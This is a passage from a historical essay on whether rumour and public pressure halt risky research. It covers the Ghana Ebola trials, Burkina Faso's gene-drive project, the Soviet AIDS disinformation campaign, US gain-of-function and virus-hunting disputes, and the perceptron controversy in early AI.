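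As the dispute went on, the false claim became harder to separate from the fair ones. At first many articles called the trials secret, but later ones more often complained about a lack of information. On 12 June the Ghana Academy of Arts and Sciences called the trials unsafe and asked ten technical questions, including whether the carrier virus might itself cause disease. The university running the Hohoe trial answered all ten on 26 June. Newspapers were still reprinting the questions on 5 July, and only one article in the sample reported the answers. Kummervold and colleagues suggest that public figures who had opposed the trials early on may have looked for better arguments to avoid embarrassment.

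Thompson, who interviewed 18 Ghanaian media workers and read 245 readers' comments, thinks it is a mistake to attribute the opposition to ignorance. Commenters often mentioned the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Memories of real abuse had already helped cause a boycott of polio vaccination in northern Nigeria. In 2003 a leader of the boycott gave as his reason a 1996 antibiotic trial in Kano in which eleven children died. Investigators did not attribute the deaths to the drug, but the trial led to lawsuits over its ethics and a $75 million settlement. Polio cases quadrupled between 2002 and 2006, and the disease returned to several countries that had eliminated it.

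Ghana's Parliament later reversed itself. In November 2015 its health committee reported that no Ebola trial had been under way and that it was convinced the vaccine approved for testing was safe, according to Citi FM's *Parliament makes ‘U-turn’ on Ebola vaccination* (2015). Parliament then approved both trials, but neither had gone ahead by 2017.

GSK had planned its trial for five countries, including Ghana, and ran it in the other four. Tapia, Sow and colleagues (2020) report in *Safety, reactogenicity, and immunogenicity of a chimpanzee adenovirus vectored Ebola vaccine* that 3,013 adults in Cameroon, Mali, Nigeria and Senegal received at least one injection. In the main comparison, 11 people given the vaccine and 18 given a placebo had serious medical problems, and the investigators attributed none of these to the vaccine. The campaign kept the research out of Ghana but did not stop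 it, and Ghana lost a chance to have some of its people vaccinated before a possible outbreak.

The rumour probably affected the decision. Sowetan's *Ghana halts Ebola vaccine trial due to community protests* (2015) quoted a ministry spokesman as saying the minister had suspended the trials "because the people said they don’t want it". One member of Parliament described phone calls from panicking constituents. But the governing party and the opposition were also competing to look protective, and people really had not been consulted. Nobody can say whether the lack of consultation alone would have halted the trials.

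### Burkina Faso, 2025

Target Malaria, a research consortium, began work in Burkina Faso in 2012. It hopes eventually to use a gene drive, the technique Kevin Esvelt pioneered, to reduce the number of mosquitoes that carry malaria. The disease killed about 610,000 people in 2024, most of them in Africa. The Gates Foundation and Open Philanthropy paid for much of the project.

False stories about it had been circulating for at least a year before the government acted. In March 2024, AIRA (2024), a network that tracks health rumours in Africa, reported a claim that the mosquitoes were part of a Western plot to make money from the malaria vaccine. It linked those spreading the claim to Russian groups. *Russian Health Disinformation Effort Puts Lives at Risk* (2024), published in the US military's ADF Magazine, reported that other social media users accused Bill Gates of spreading HIV and Ebola.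 Egountchi Behanzin, an activist with more than 600,000 followers, said that malaria and dengue had increased since the mosquitoes arrived. He could give no scientific evidence when an interviewer asked for it, The Spokesman-Review reported in October 2024.

In July 2025, the national biosafety and environmental agencies nevertheless authorised a release, and an ethics committee approved it. The villages concerned had also agreed, according to Target Malaria (2025). On 11 August, researchers released about 16,000 male mosquitoes that were modified to have almost only male offspring but did not carry a gene drive.

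A week later, police raided the research institute in Bobo-Dioulasso. *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025) describes officers sealing laboratories and searching staff's pockets for mosquitoes. The government halted the project on 22 August. Researchers killed the remaining insects in the laboratory, and a government team sprayed the village with insecticide.

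Some of the project's local critics had a more serious case. Ali Tapsoba, who speaks for a Burkinabè coalition that monitors biotechnology, wants a moratorium because reducing mosquito populations could have unpredictable effects on the environment. He asked for the precautionary principle, the idea that those who propose a risky action should show that it is safe, to be strictly followed. Ifedayo Adetifa, a former head of Nigeria's disease control agency, thinks African countries should own the data, make the final decision and settle in advance who is liable for any harm, but he is not calling for a ban. UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves* (2026) reports both views.

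These objections apply most strongly to gene drives, which are designed to spread through a whole population. A village can consent to a release of ordinary modified males, but it cannot consent for all the other places a gene-drive mosquito might go. Telling people that the mosquitoes carry HIV does not help them think about that problem.

T-Invariant's *No Mosquito in the Ointment* (2025) attributes the closure to a Russian-coordinated disinformation campaign, combined with anti-Western feeling and the work of local activists. The timing makes it hard to treat the rumours as the main cause, since they had already been circulating for over a year when the regulators gave their approval. The country's military rulers had also revoked the licences of 21 foreign or foreign-funded organisations in June and July, and EWN's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* notes that some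 of the disinformation appeared on social media sites linked to the government. The rumours may have persuaded officials, or officials may have found them useful for a decision they already wanted to make.

The work has continued elsewhere. Ugandan scientists are studying the male-bias mosquitoes in a laboratory, and Target Malaria hopes to start field trials of a gene drive somewhere in Africa by 2030. But Mark Benedict, a mosquito geneticist who used to work for the project, told Kupferschmidt that finding sites for field tests had become a lot harder.

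### The Fort Detrick story

In July 1983 *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet newspaper in New Delhi, printed a letter from an unnamed American scientist. The letter claimed that the US military had created the AIDS virus at Fort Detrick, the Army's centre for biological research in Maryland. The Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* repeated the story in October 1985 and cited *Patriot* as its source. The next year Jakob Segal, a retired East German biophysicist, gave the story a scientific form by arguing that the Army had made the virus by joining two existing ones. By the end of 1987 the story had appeared in more than 80 countries.

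The story was false. HIV descends from a chimpanzee virus that passed to people in Central Africa in the early twentieth century, long before anyone could engineer a virus. But the story sounded plausible because the Army had developed biological weapons at Fort Detrick until President Nixon ended the programme in 1969. Defensive research continued there, and people could fairly ask how closely anyone supervised it, even though the claim about AIDS was false.

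Soviet scientists publicly disowned the story in 1987 after American protests, and in 1992 the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service acknowledged the KGB's part in it, but some people still believed it. DiFonzo and Bordia's book *Rumor Psychology* lists the claim that AIDS came from a Western laboratory among the false rumours widespread in Africa. In Laura Bogart and Sheryl Thorburn's survey of 500 African Americans, published in 2005, nearly half thought HIV was man-made. Men with stronger beliefs of this kind used condoms less consistently. The Soviet campaign was only one source of such beliefs, but it made them more familiar.

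Fort Detrick continued its research. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was secretly running the largest biological weapons programme in history, in breach of a treaty it had signed in 1972, so anyone who acted on the rumour would have been campaigning against the wrong country's laboratories.

Checkable evidence did eventually stop some of the work at Fort Detrick. In 2019 federal inspectors found faults in how its main laboratory decontaminated wastewater and ordered it to suspend research on the most dangerous pathogens. The laboratory resumed the work after fixing the faults.

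### Does rumour stop the right projects?

A campaigner might accept that rumours are often false but still hope that they tend to stop dangerous research. Whether they do depends on how much more likely a rumour is to stop a dangerous project than a safe one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 research projects are dangerous. Campaigners who rely on checkable evidence stop 60 per cent of the dangerous projects and 5 per cent of the safe ones. Campaigners who rely on rumour stop 40 per cent of both kinds, because a frightening story is equally easy to tell about either.

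| Method | Dangerous projects stopped (of 10) | Safe projects stopped (of 90) | Share of stopped projects that were dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable evidence | 6 | 4.5 | about 57% |
| Rumour | 4 | 36 | 10% |

With rumour, the share of stopped projects that are dangerous is the same as if the campaigners had picked projects at random. A more powerful rumour doesn't raise that share. If it stopped 90 per cent of each kind, it would close 9 dangerous projects and 81 safe ones, and the share would still be 10 per cent. Evidence does better because it is twelve times as likely to stop a dangerous project as a safe one (60 per cent against 5).

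Rumour could work better against dangerous projects than against safe ones, or worse. If rumours usually started with worried employees, they might stop 40 per cent of the dangerous projects and 10 per cent of the safe ones. About 31 per cent of the stopped projects would then be dangerous. But the most dangerous projects may also be the most secretive. The researchers in Ghana and Burkina Faso were vulnerable because they had asked regulators, ethics committees and local people for permission, which a secret weapons laboratory doesn't do. If rumour stopped 10 per cent of the dangerous projects and 40 per cent of the safe ones, less than 3 per cent of the stopped projects would be dangerous.

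The two African cases fit the pessimistic version better. The rumours spread because of a terrifying disease, foreign money and an unfamiliar technology, none of which distinguishes a dangerous project from a safe one. The lobbyists in Kempner's study apparently chose their targets by searching for keywords, which is not much better at identifying dangerous research.

Someone who fears extinction can answer that it is worth losing nine safe projects to stop one that might kill everyone. The arithmetic doesn't rule this out, but the ratio is worse for a campaigner who already uses evidence. Evidence has stopped 6 of the 10 dangerous projects, so a rumour aimed at everything left would stop 40 per cent of the other 4. That is 1.6 dangerous projects and about 34 safe ones, or about 21 safe projects for each dangerous one. Some of those safe projects may also protect against a catastrophe, as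 the vaccine in Ghana was meant to prevent an epidemic.

### When a campaign that was right gets caught

Suppose journalists discover that critics of a dangerous project invented a story about it. The project is still just as dangerous, but the critics' genuine evidence now comes from people known to have lied.

With the invented numbers, evidence and rumour together stop 7.6 of the 10 dangerous projects before the exposure. If the exposure cuts the success rate of the evidence from 60 per cent to about 33 per cent, they stop only 6, the same number that evidence alone would have stopped if nobody had lied. This generously assumes that the rumours work as well as ever after the exposure. If nobody believes them any more, any loss of trust in the evidence means that the campaign stops fewer projects than an honest one would have.

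Real cases suggest that exposure does not always hurt the people who spread a false story. Ghana's Parliament established that there had been no secret trial, but the trials did not happen. By then the group behind the press release had dropped out of the news. If its only aim was to keep the trials out of Ghana, it succeeded. A group with one local target can perhaps get away with a falsehood because it doesn't need people to believe the group later.

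Campaigns against AI or dangerous virology, by contrast, need people to believe them for a long time, because they have to persuade new officials after each election and answer each new company or experiment. Health officials also need people to keep believing them. American Scientist warns that authorities lose credibility when they label a claim false and it turns out to be true or at least possible, as with the theory that COVID-19 began with a laboratory leak. Officials who had been right about most other things still had to deal with people who remembered that error.

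Distrust can also harm people who told the truth. In Kano, the distrust that followed a drug company's trial spread to a polio campaign run by other organisations seven years later. If one group of AI critics fabricated evidence, a company could bring it up whenever any critic spoke, and most listeners wouldn't know which group had done it. Fake accounts posing as critics could do similar damage even if no critic had lied.

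If the public learns that campaigners are willing to lie, but only in emergencies, it has a reason to doubt their most serious warnings in particular. For a movement whose main message is that AI could kill everyone, that would mean doubting nearly everything it says.

A loss of trust in the campaigners matters more when their audience can't check the claim independently. Specialists could check the claims about mirror life, but a member of Parliament deciding about superintelligence must rely much more on other people's word.

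## Does public pressure stop research? The biosecurity record

Governments have several times had to judge biological research that few officials could assess. Three American disputes over such research have gone on long enough to show what became of the work: recombinant DNA in the 1970s, gain-of-function experiments on influenza since 2011, and the collection of unknown viruses from wild animals. In all three, critics warned that the research could start an epidemic, and at least part of it was eventually halted.

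### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different sources, usually so that bacteria will copy it. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, joined DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. He planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and carry tumour genes into people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

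In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists to defer two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one type would give bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have. The other would link genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. The signatories advised caution, but not a pause, for a third type, which joined ordinary animal DNA to plasmids.

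Many scientists protested the moratorium, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed it. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had recently developed the basic method for cloning genes. As with mirror life, some of the people asking for the pause were giving up experiments of their own, though not for long, because the letter also called for an international meeting to decide what to do next.

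About 150 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, attended that meeting, in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Scheffler (2025) notes in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that they met to discuss the conditions under which the research should proceed, not whether it should. They agreed that most of the research could resume with suitable containment. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines based largely on their discussions. These set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and required some experiments to use strains of bacteria unlikely to spread to people.

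Some critics objected to the scientists settling the matter among themselves. Science for the People, a left-wing group that grew out of the antiwar movement, had told the Asilomar participants in an open letter that they could not make such decisions without the public. Its members in Cambridge, Massachusetts, soon had an example at Harvard, which wanted to build a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA. In February 1976, the university announced a public meeting in the classified advertisements of a local newspaper. The notice mentioned tumours, viruses and plasmids but not recombinant DNA, and hardly anyone came.

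Several Harvard biologists opposed the laboratory too. One said he would move his office if the university built it. Scientists who shared his concern invited a city councillor to watch an internal review, and in June the *Boston Phoenix* put the dispute on its cover. One of the mayor's secretaries showed him the article.

The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, knew little about molecular biology but had fought Harvard for years. He had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve the city's parking problem. His supporters lived near the factories of East Cambridge, and he suspected that his father had died of a disease caught at work. Science for the People warned that the laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a daycare centre. At the council's hearings that summer, Vellucci asked why anyone would put such a laboratory in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. When a Harvard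 biochemist offered reassurance, Vellucci recalled waking up as a boy to find millions of dead fish in the Charles River.

Harvard's defenders sometimes made things worse. Trying to calm people, the chair of the university's biohazards committee had asked the *Phoenix* why people were talking only about Cambridge, since visitors came from everywhere and an escaped organism would concern the whole world.

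Scheffler thinks Vellucci's lasting contribution was to turn recombinant DNA into a question of city public health. Massachusetts cities had broad powers to remove anything that might injure public health, so the council, unlike Science for the People, could halt the research. It imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a citizen review board of clerical workers, physicians, neighbourhood leaders and others. The city extended the moratorium while the board was sitting. In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines and some stricter local safeguards. The council made these rules law the next month.

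Public pressure therefore delayed the work in one city by about half a year and added some rules. The campaign also had unusual advantages, since dissenting scientists inside Harvard alerted the councillors, who had legal authority that most campaigners lack.

The national guidelines were a bigger obstacle for some researchers. In 1978 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert took his team to Porton Down, a British military research centre, because the guidelines required maximum containment for work with the human insulin gene. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in California, made human insulin in bacteria first. It used synthetic DNA, which the guidelines didn't cover.

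Companies later came to like having local rules. In June 1982, while Biogen was negotiating with Cambridge over a pilot factory, a technician at its laboratory there poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink. Biogen's president sampled water from the sewers and answered questions from city officials. Scheffler argues that a company about to spend heavily on a building wanted to know in advance what the town would allow, and that Cambridge could tell it. By 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had passed their own rules, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology in the world. The rules didn't drive companies out, though Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted many of them anyway.

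The 1974 letter called for a temporary pause because its signatories did not know whether the research was dangerous, and they arranged a way to find out and resume. Nobody has traced an outbreak to recombinant DNA, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines within a few years, but that does not make the letter a false alarm. NIH (2026) did not propose replacing the guidelines until August of this year, when it put forward a policy covering all biohazards.

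### The ferret experiments

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had done something similar with a hybrid of H5N1 and a human flu virus. The NIH had paid for both projects. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people.

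At first the argument was about publication. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended that the journals leave out the details someone would need to repeat the work. Critics soon objected that nobody should have done the experiments at all.

The NIH, which had funded the research, sided with the researchers. On 30 December its director, Francis Collins, and two senior colleagues, Anthony Fauci and Gary Nabel, defended the work in the *Washington Post* under the headline "A flu risk worth taking". Fauci expanded on this defence in a journal article the following autumn. He thought a pandemic was more likely to begin in nature than in a laboratory, and that scientists had to take some risks to stay ahead of it. He also wrote that researchers had a duty to answer the public's concerns respectfully, even if this delayed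 important experiments.

The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson is still angry about these articles. In *The Fauci factor*, written for the campaign group Biosafety Now, he objects that nobody had weighed the risks and benefits of the experiments beforehand. He adds that virologists had never predicted a pandemic, and that the next one came from a coronavirus. He also believes the first article silenced other virologists, because its authors ran the agency that paid for those virologists' research. That is plausible, but he offers little evidence for it, and hundreds of scientists signed public criticisms of such experiments in 2014.

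In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible. They said they were confident the work was safe, and wanted time to explain its benefits while governments considered what rules it needed. The pause lasted about a year. Meanwhile the advisory board looked at revised versions of the two papers and changed its mind, and both appeared in full by the end of June 2012. In January 2013 the researchers ended the pause in countries that had decided on their rules.

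The flu researchers' pause resembles the one in 1974, but their motives were different. Berg and his co-signatories were unsure whether their own experiments were safe, whereas the flu researchers paused because other people had doubts. A year of argument did not persuade the flu researchers that their critics were right.

### The funding pause

In the summer of 2014 the American government had a series of embarrassing accidents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax. A worker found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. Then the CDC disclosed that one of its laboratories had contaminated a sample of mild bird flu with H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory.

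A few days later a group of scientists, including the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, formed the Cambridge Working Group. They wanted a halt to experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until someone had credibly assessed the risks and benefits and compared them with safer ways of learning the same things. They proposed a modern version of Asilomar as a starting point. Within weeks, virologists responded by forming Scientists for Science. Its members said that research on dangerous pathogens could be done safely, that existing rules were adequate, and that understanding and treating infectious disease required such work. Each group collected signatures from a couple of hundred scientists or more.

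That October the White House paused new federal funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop such work voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten of them.

Both groups could claim to speak for science, so their petitions roughly offset each other. But a petition could not rebut the accidents, which had happened in government laboratories that were supposed to be among the most careful in the country. The White House mentioned the accidents when it announced the pause. The decision also came from above the NIH, whose leaders had defended the research in public.

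The best-known numerical estimate of the danger appeared only in December. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, started from records suggesting about two infections of laboratory workers for every thousand years of work in a high-containment laboratory. They assumed a 5 to 60 per cent chance that one such infection would spread widely. Multiplying the two gave each laboratory between about a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of starting a pandemic. They then multiplied this by a range of possible death tolls and estimated an average of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory did the work.

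Fouchier answered that these figures came from laboratories unlike his own, which vaccinated its staff and had extra layers of protection. He calculated that such a pandemic should not be expected for billions of years. Officials could not check either estimate without a lot of help, so their judgment depended largely on whether they trusted laboratories to follow their own procedures, which had become harder to do in 2014.

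The pause ended in December 2017, when the first Trump administration adopted a framework for reviewing risky proposals one by one. In early 2019 *Science* reported that the government had approved new work in both Kawaoka's and Fouchier's programmes without a public announcement. The critics had won a three-year pause and a review procedure, but they had not ended the experiments.

### From review to prohibition

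The Biden administration wrote a stricter policy in 2024, and universities prepared for it to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order telling the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also called for an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research", and the NIH suspended projects that might qualify. The science office missed its September deadline, and Reason (2025) quoted an expert who saw no practical reason for the delay.

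The replacement policy, which the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July, was more than ten months late. It bars federal funding for research that meets two conditions. The research must aim for, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent spread more easily, infect new hosts or resist treatment. It must also be research that "could result in significant negative societal consequences". A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms. Research that might lead to one of the seven outcomes can go ahead only if a new independent body decides that it falls outside the ban. Purely computational work is mostly exempt.

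In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition on such research. The prohibition applies only to federal funding, though universities that take federal money for life sciences must also report any such work they do with other money. A private company can still legally run the experiments, and the government acknowledges in the policy that preventing this would take a new law.

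Microbiologists disliked the breadth of the ban. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supported strong oversight but said that shutting down these categories of research would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should pay for safer facilities and better training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

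Some people who had wanted tighter rules were also uneasy. According to a report carried by the Chinese site Huxiu in September 2026, Lipsitch, now at Stanford, thought the policy might prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to scare people away from infectious disease research in general. The same report counted 40 projects still on hold after the government suspended them in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

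The penalties give researchers a reason to be overcautious. A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly falls under the ban must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. One who fails to recognise and report it can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Because the definition depends on what *could* harm society, a sensible university may tell its staff to avoid work that comes close to meeting it. Kempner's survey of NIH researchers found that some had dropped studies even though no grants had been cancelled, and in this case the government has suspended dozens.

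NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects paused until the agency has issued its own guidance and the review body has been set up. The guidance was due in mid-November. On its *Regulatory and Policy Changes* page, which already included notices from November, Harvard Medical School still told its researchers to watch for the guidance.

### Virus hunting

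Gain-of-function researchers change viruses in a laboratory, while virus hunters look for existing ones, mostly in bats, rodents and other wild animals, hoping to find the virus that could cause the next pandemic before it reaches people. Critics accuse virus hunters of creating the danger they want to prevent. They argue that a field worker may catch something from a bat, a sample may leak on its way to the laboratory, and a published list of the most dangerous viruses may help a terrorist choose one.

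The US Agency for International Development (USAID) ran the largest such programme, PREDICT, from 2009 to 2020 and spent more than $200 million on it. Makowski's *Zoonotic Disease Research Program Shut Down* reports that its researchers found more than 1,000 new viruses, including a new kind of Ebola, and trained thousands of people. The programme had many critics. In 2018 the biologists Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen warned in *Nature* that virus hunters were making promises about preventing disease that they could not keep. But PREDICT closed because its ten-year funding cycle ran out, and nothing suggests that its critics caused this. USAID extended the programme for a few months when COVID-19 appeared.

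Its successor, DEEP VZN (pronounced "deep vision"), lasted a much shorter time. USAID launched it in October 2021 and chose Washington State University to run it, with $125 million over five years. The university told the agency that the project might detect as many as 12,000 new viruses. Most of what outsiders know about its end comes from *US quietly terminates a controversial $125m wildlife virus hunting program* (2023), an article in The BMJ by the investigative reporter David Willman.

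| Date | What happened | Public or private |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | USAID announces DEEP VZN | Public |
| 23 November 2021 | Republican senators Lindsey Graham and James Risch write to USAID's head, Samantha Power, with their concerns | Private |
| December 2021 | Two White House biosecurity officials, Jason Matheny and Daniel Gastfriend, advise Power to close the project | Private |
| 8 December 2021 | Kevin Esvelt warns a House committee that terrorists could exploit the discoveries | Public |
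| March and November 2022 | USAID tells grantees to avoid collecting viruses until it has reviewed safety | Private |
| 10 April 2023 | The *Washington Post* reports the White House warnings | Public |
| 16 May 2023 | Risch writes to Power that he is still unconvinced | Private |
| July 2023 | USAID tells Senate staff that it is ending the project | Private |
| 7 September 2023 | The BMJ reports the closure | Public |

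USAID had tried to save the project. In July 2022 its head of global health, Atul Gawande, sent the senators an 11-page letter about planned safeguards, such as regular visits to field sites. Power described further safeguards in April 2023. Risch answered that the agency did not control its contractors well enough and that, even if it did, a development agency should not be hunting viruses.

As the senior Republican on the Senate committee that oversees foreign aid, Risch could ask agencies not to spend money, and they usually respect such a "hold". In a statement published by Vote Smart, he said he had held all funding for the programme. He can't have stopped all of it, because the university and its partners spent about $7.6 million (Donovan Smith, 2023, *Biden administration quashes virus research after critics raise safety concerns*), or about 6 per cent of the budget. Fronteras Desk's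 *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled* reports that the project never received permission to begin fieldwork.

The researchers accepted that collecting viruses was risky, but said they had wanted to help scientists in Africa, Asia and Latin America do it more safely. Tom Kawula, who directed Washington State's school for global health, blamed politics outside the researchers' control. USAID said the decision was not a judgement on the university. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *US halts virus hunting research program amid concerns over outbreak risks*, the agency told the *Washington Post* that it was expanding other work on emerging diseases in dozens of countries.

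### Letters and headlines

DEEP VZN is the closest of the three cases to a clear-cut stop, and most of the pressure on it was private. USAID first told its grantees to avoid collecting viruses more than a year before the *Washington Post* article, so press coverage did not cause that decision. The most likely causes are White House advice and the senators' questions. Two weeks after the article appeared, Power was still promising safeguards and had not agreed to close the project.

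Publicity probably helped to end the programme. Matheny had given the private advice himself and so had reason to stress its importance, but he told Willman that the new media scrutiny had contributed, along with serious concerns about safety. A hold on the programme's funds is also easier to maintain when newspapers are asking whether it might start a pandemic.

The public and private efforts were also connected by timing. Matheny and Gastfriend first contacted Power when they learned that Esvelt was about to testify. His argument did not need to persuade the public, because it gave the two officials, who probably already agreed with him, a reason to act that week. It was public only in the sense that anyone could have listened to him address the committee. On the same day, the White House science adviser, Eric Lander, expressed his own doubts about virus hunting to a different panel.

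The project was also easy to stop. It had one funder, it had barely started, and USAID lost little by closing it. The critics needed to win over only one supporting group, and they had allies in the White House and on the committee that oversaw the agency's budget.

Influenza research was harder to stop because its funder believed in it. Fauci and Collins had heard the objections and rejected them, so critics had to persuade someone with authority over the NIH. A public outcry was the main reason researchers paused their own work in 2012. Lab accidents seem to have contributed more to the 2014 funding pause than anything campaigners did that summer, but the Cambridge Working Group may have determined how the government responded to them. An anthrax scare at the CDC was a reason to inspect the CDC, but someone had to argue that it also justified pausing funding for flu experiments elsewhere.

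Cambridge in 1976 comes closest to the popular picture of an alarmed public confronting scientists. It also produced the mildest result, because the citizens on the board had time to hear both sides and decided that the research could continue. This might lead a campaigner who wants a complete stop to avoid citizen boards, but it should encourage anyone who is unsure whether the research is dangerous.

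All three cases are American, and people remember them because something happened. Funders must also have received private letters that they ignored, and these are even harder to trace than failed protests. We can tell from the record that quiet advice to a funder sometimes works, but not how often it fails.

### What COVID-19 changed

Arguments about dangerous research were respectable long before COVID-19. As Reason points out, fears that a laboratory accident might cause a pandemic were once mainstream, and governments of both parties had restricted gain-of-function research. The 1974 moratorium and both pauses in flu research predated suspicions about Wuhan.

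That suspicion gave the critics a possible example of a research accident that killed millions of people. American intelligence agencies concluded that the pandemic probably began either when a virus passed from an animal to a person or through a research accident, and nobody has proved which. PREDICT had supported work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, one of the laboratories under suspicion. The NIH had also paid for experiments there through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York research group. In October 2021 the NIH told Congress that some mice in those experiments had shown unexpected viral growth, and that EcoHealth had not reported it promptly as its grant required. EcoHealth disputed this. The viruses involved were too different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source, but the episode suggested that the NIH did not know what it was funding.

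Graham and Risch sent their first letter about DEEP VZN a month later and cited the open questions about COVID-19's origin. Thiravat Hemachudha, a Bangkok scientist who had helped lead PREDICT, had similar doubts. He turned down further American funding because he had come to see virus hunting as unacceptably dangerous and because nobody knew how the pandemic had started. Like Berg, he held back because of uncertainty. That is reasonable, since even a modest chance that research killed millions of people should affect what a government funds next.

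The suspicion also made the dispute more partisan and made it harder to discuss a single experiment without taking a position on Wuhan. The restrictions have grown much wider too. In 2014 the government paused work on three kinds of virus and commissioned a study of the risks. The 2026 policy covers every kind of biological agent and bans work that earlier policies mostly sent for review. COVID-19 is one reason for the change, along with mirror life and fears that AI could help someone build a weapon. But it is hard to imagine so broad a ban if the pandemic had clearly begun on a farm.

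Officials may also feel less need to explain themselves. DEEP VZN's opponents and defenders spent more than a year exchanging letters about specific safeguards. In June 2025 the NIH ordered its own virus-hunting network to stop work. It had launched the network's ten centres five years earlier with a projected $82 million and had planned to renew them. According to SafetyNews, the NIH called the research "unsafe for Americans" in its order to one centre but did not say there what the danger was.

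## Does public pressure stop research? The AI record

The NIH could halt its virus-hunting network with one order because it funded the work. AI research once depended on public funders too, and it lost their support twice, for neural networks in the United States during the 1960s and for most basic AI research in Britain after 1973. Critics contributed to both declines by arguing that the work was making little progress, but they rarely argued that it was dangerous.

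### The perceptron

A neural network is a system of simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells. Its designers show it examples and adjust the strength of the connections until it gives the right answers, instead of writing rules for the task. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built one called the perceptron, with money from the US Office of Naval Research. After a press announcement in 1958, a newspaper in Tulsa ran the headline "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks".

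Rosenblatt's rivals worked on symbolic AI, programs that apply explicit rules to symbols. Their best-known spokesman was Marvin Minsky of MIT, who had been at school with Rosenblatt and quarrelled with him at conferences. In 1963 Minsky and a colleague, Seymour Papert, began working out what perceptrons could not do, and they published the results in 1969 as *Perceptrons*. Papert later admitted that they were driven partly by seeing "funding and research energy" go to misleading projects (quoted in Olazaran 1991, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*). Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers had been trying to get money for bigger machines when the existing ones were getting nowhere.

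The simplest example of the problem is a device with two inputs, each either 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and fires if the total is greater than a threshold t. If both weights are 1 and t is 1.5, the device fires only when both inputs are 1. But no choice of weights and threshold will make it fire only when exactly one input is 1, a task known as "exclusive or". For the device to fire on either input alone, each weight would have to be greater than t, so the two together would be greater than 2t. The device must also not fire when both inputs are 0, so t can't be negative, and 2t is therefore at least as large as t. When both inputs are 1, the total is then greater than t and the device fires when it shouldn't.

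An extra layer of units between input and output solves this, but in the 1960s nobody had a reliable way to train one. Minsky and Papert's proofs did not cover networks with several trainable layers. Their pessimism about those networks was only an intuitive judgement. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in a 1970 review that the potential of perceptrons was still mostly unexplored.

Olazaran thinks the dates don't fit the usual story that *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert's 1969 book, killed neural network research. Minsky encouraged that story, telling an interviewer around 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before 1969 and that the book "put a stop to those". But researchers knew about the "exclusive or" problem by 1961, and Rosenblatt's own 1962 book listed fifteen unsolved problems. By the mid-1960s, two other leading American projects were already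 in crisis. One group moved into adaptive filters and antennas, and the other, at the Stanford Research Institute, switched to building a robot by symbolic methods.

By then symbolic AI researchers had money from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the best access to computers. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran argues that people read the proofs as a verdict on all neural networks because symbolic AI had become established and its researchers needed to justify its position.

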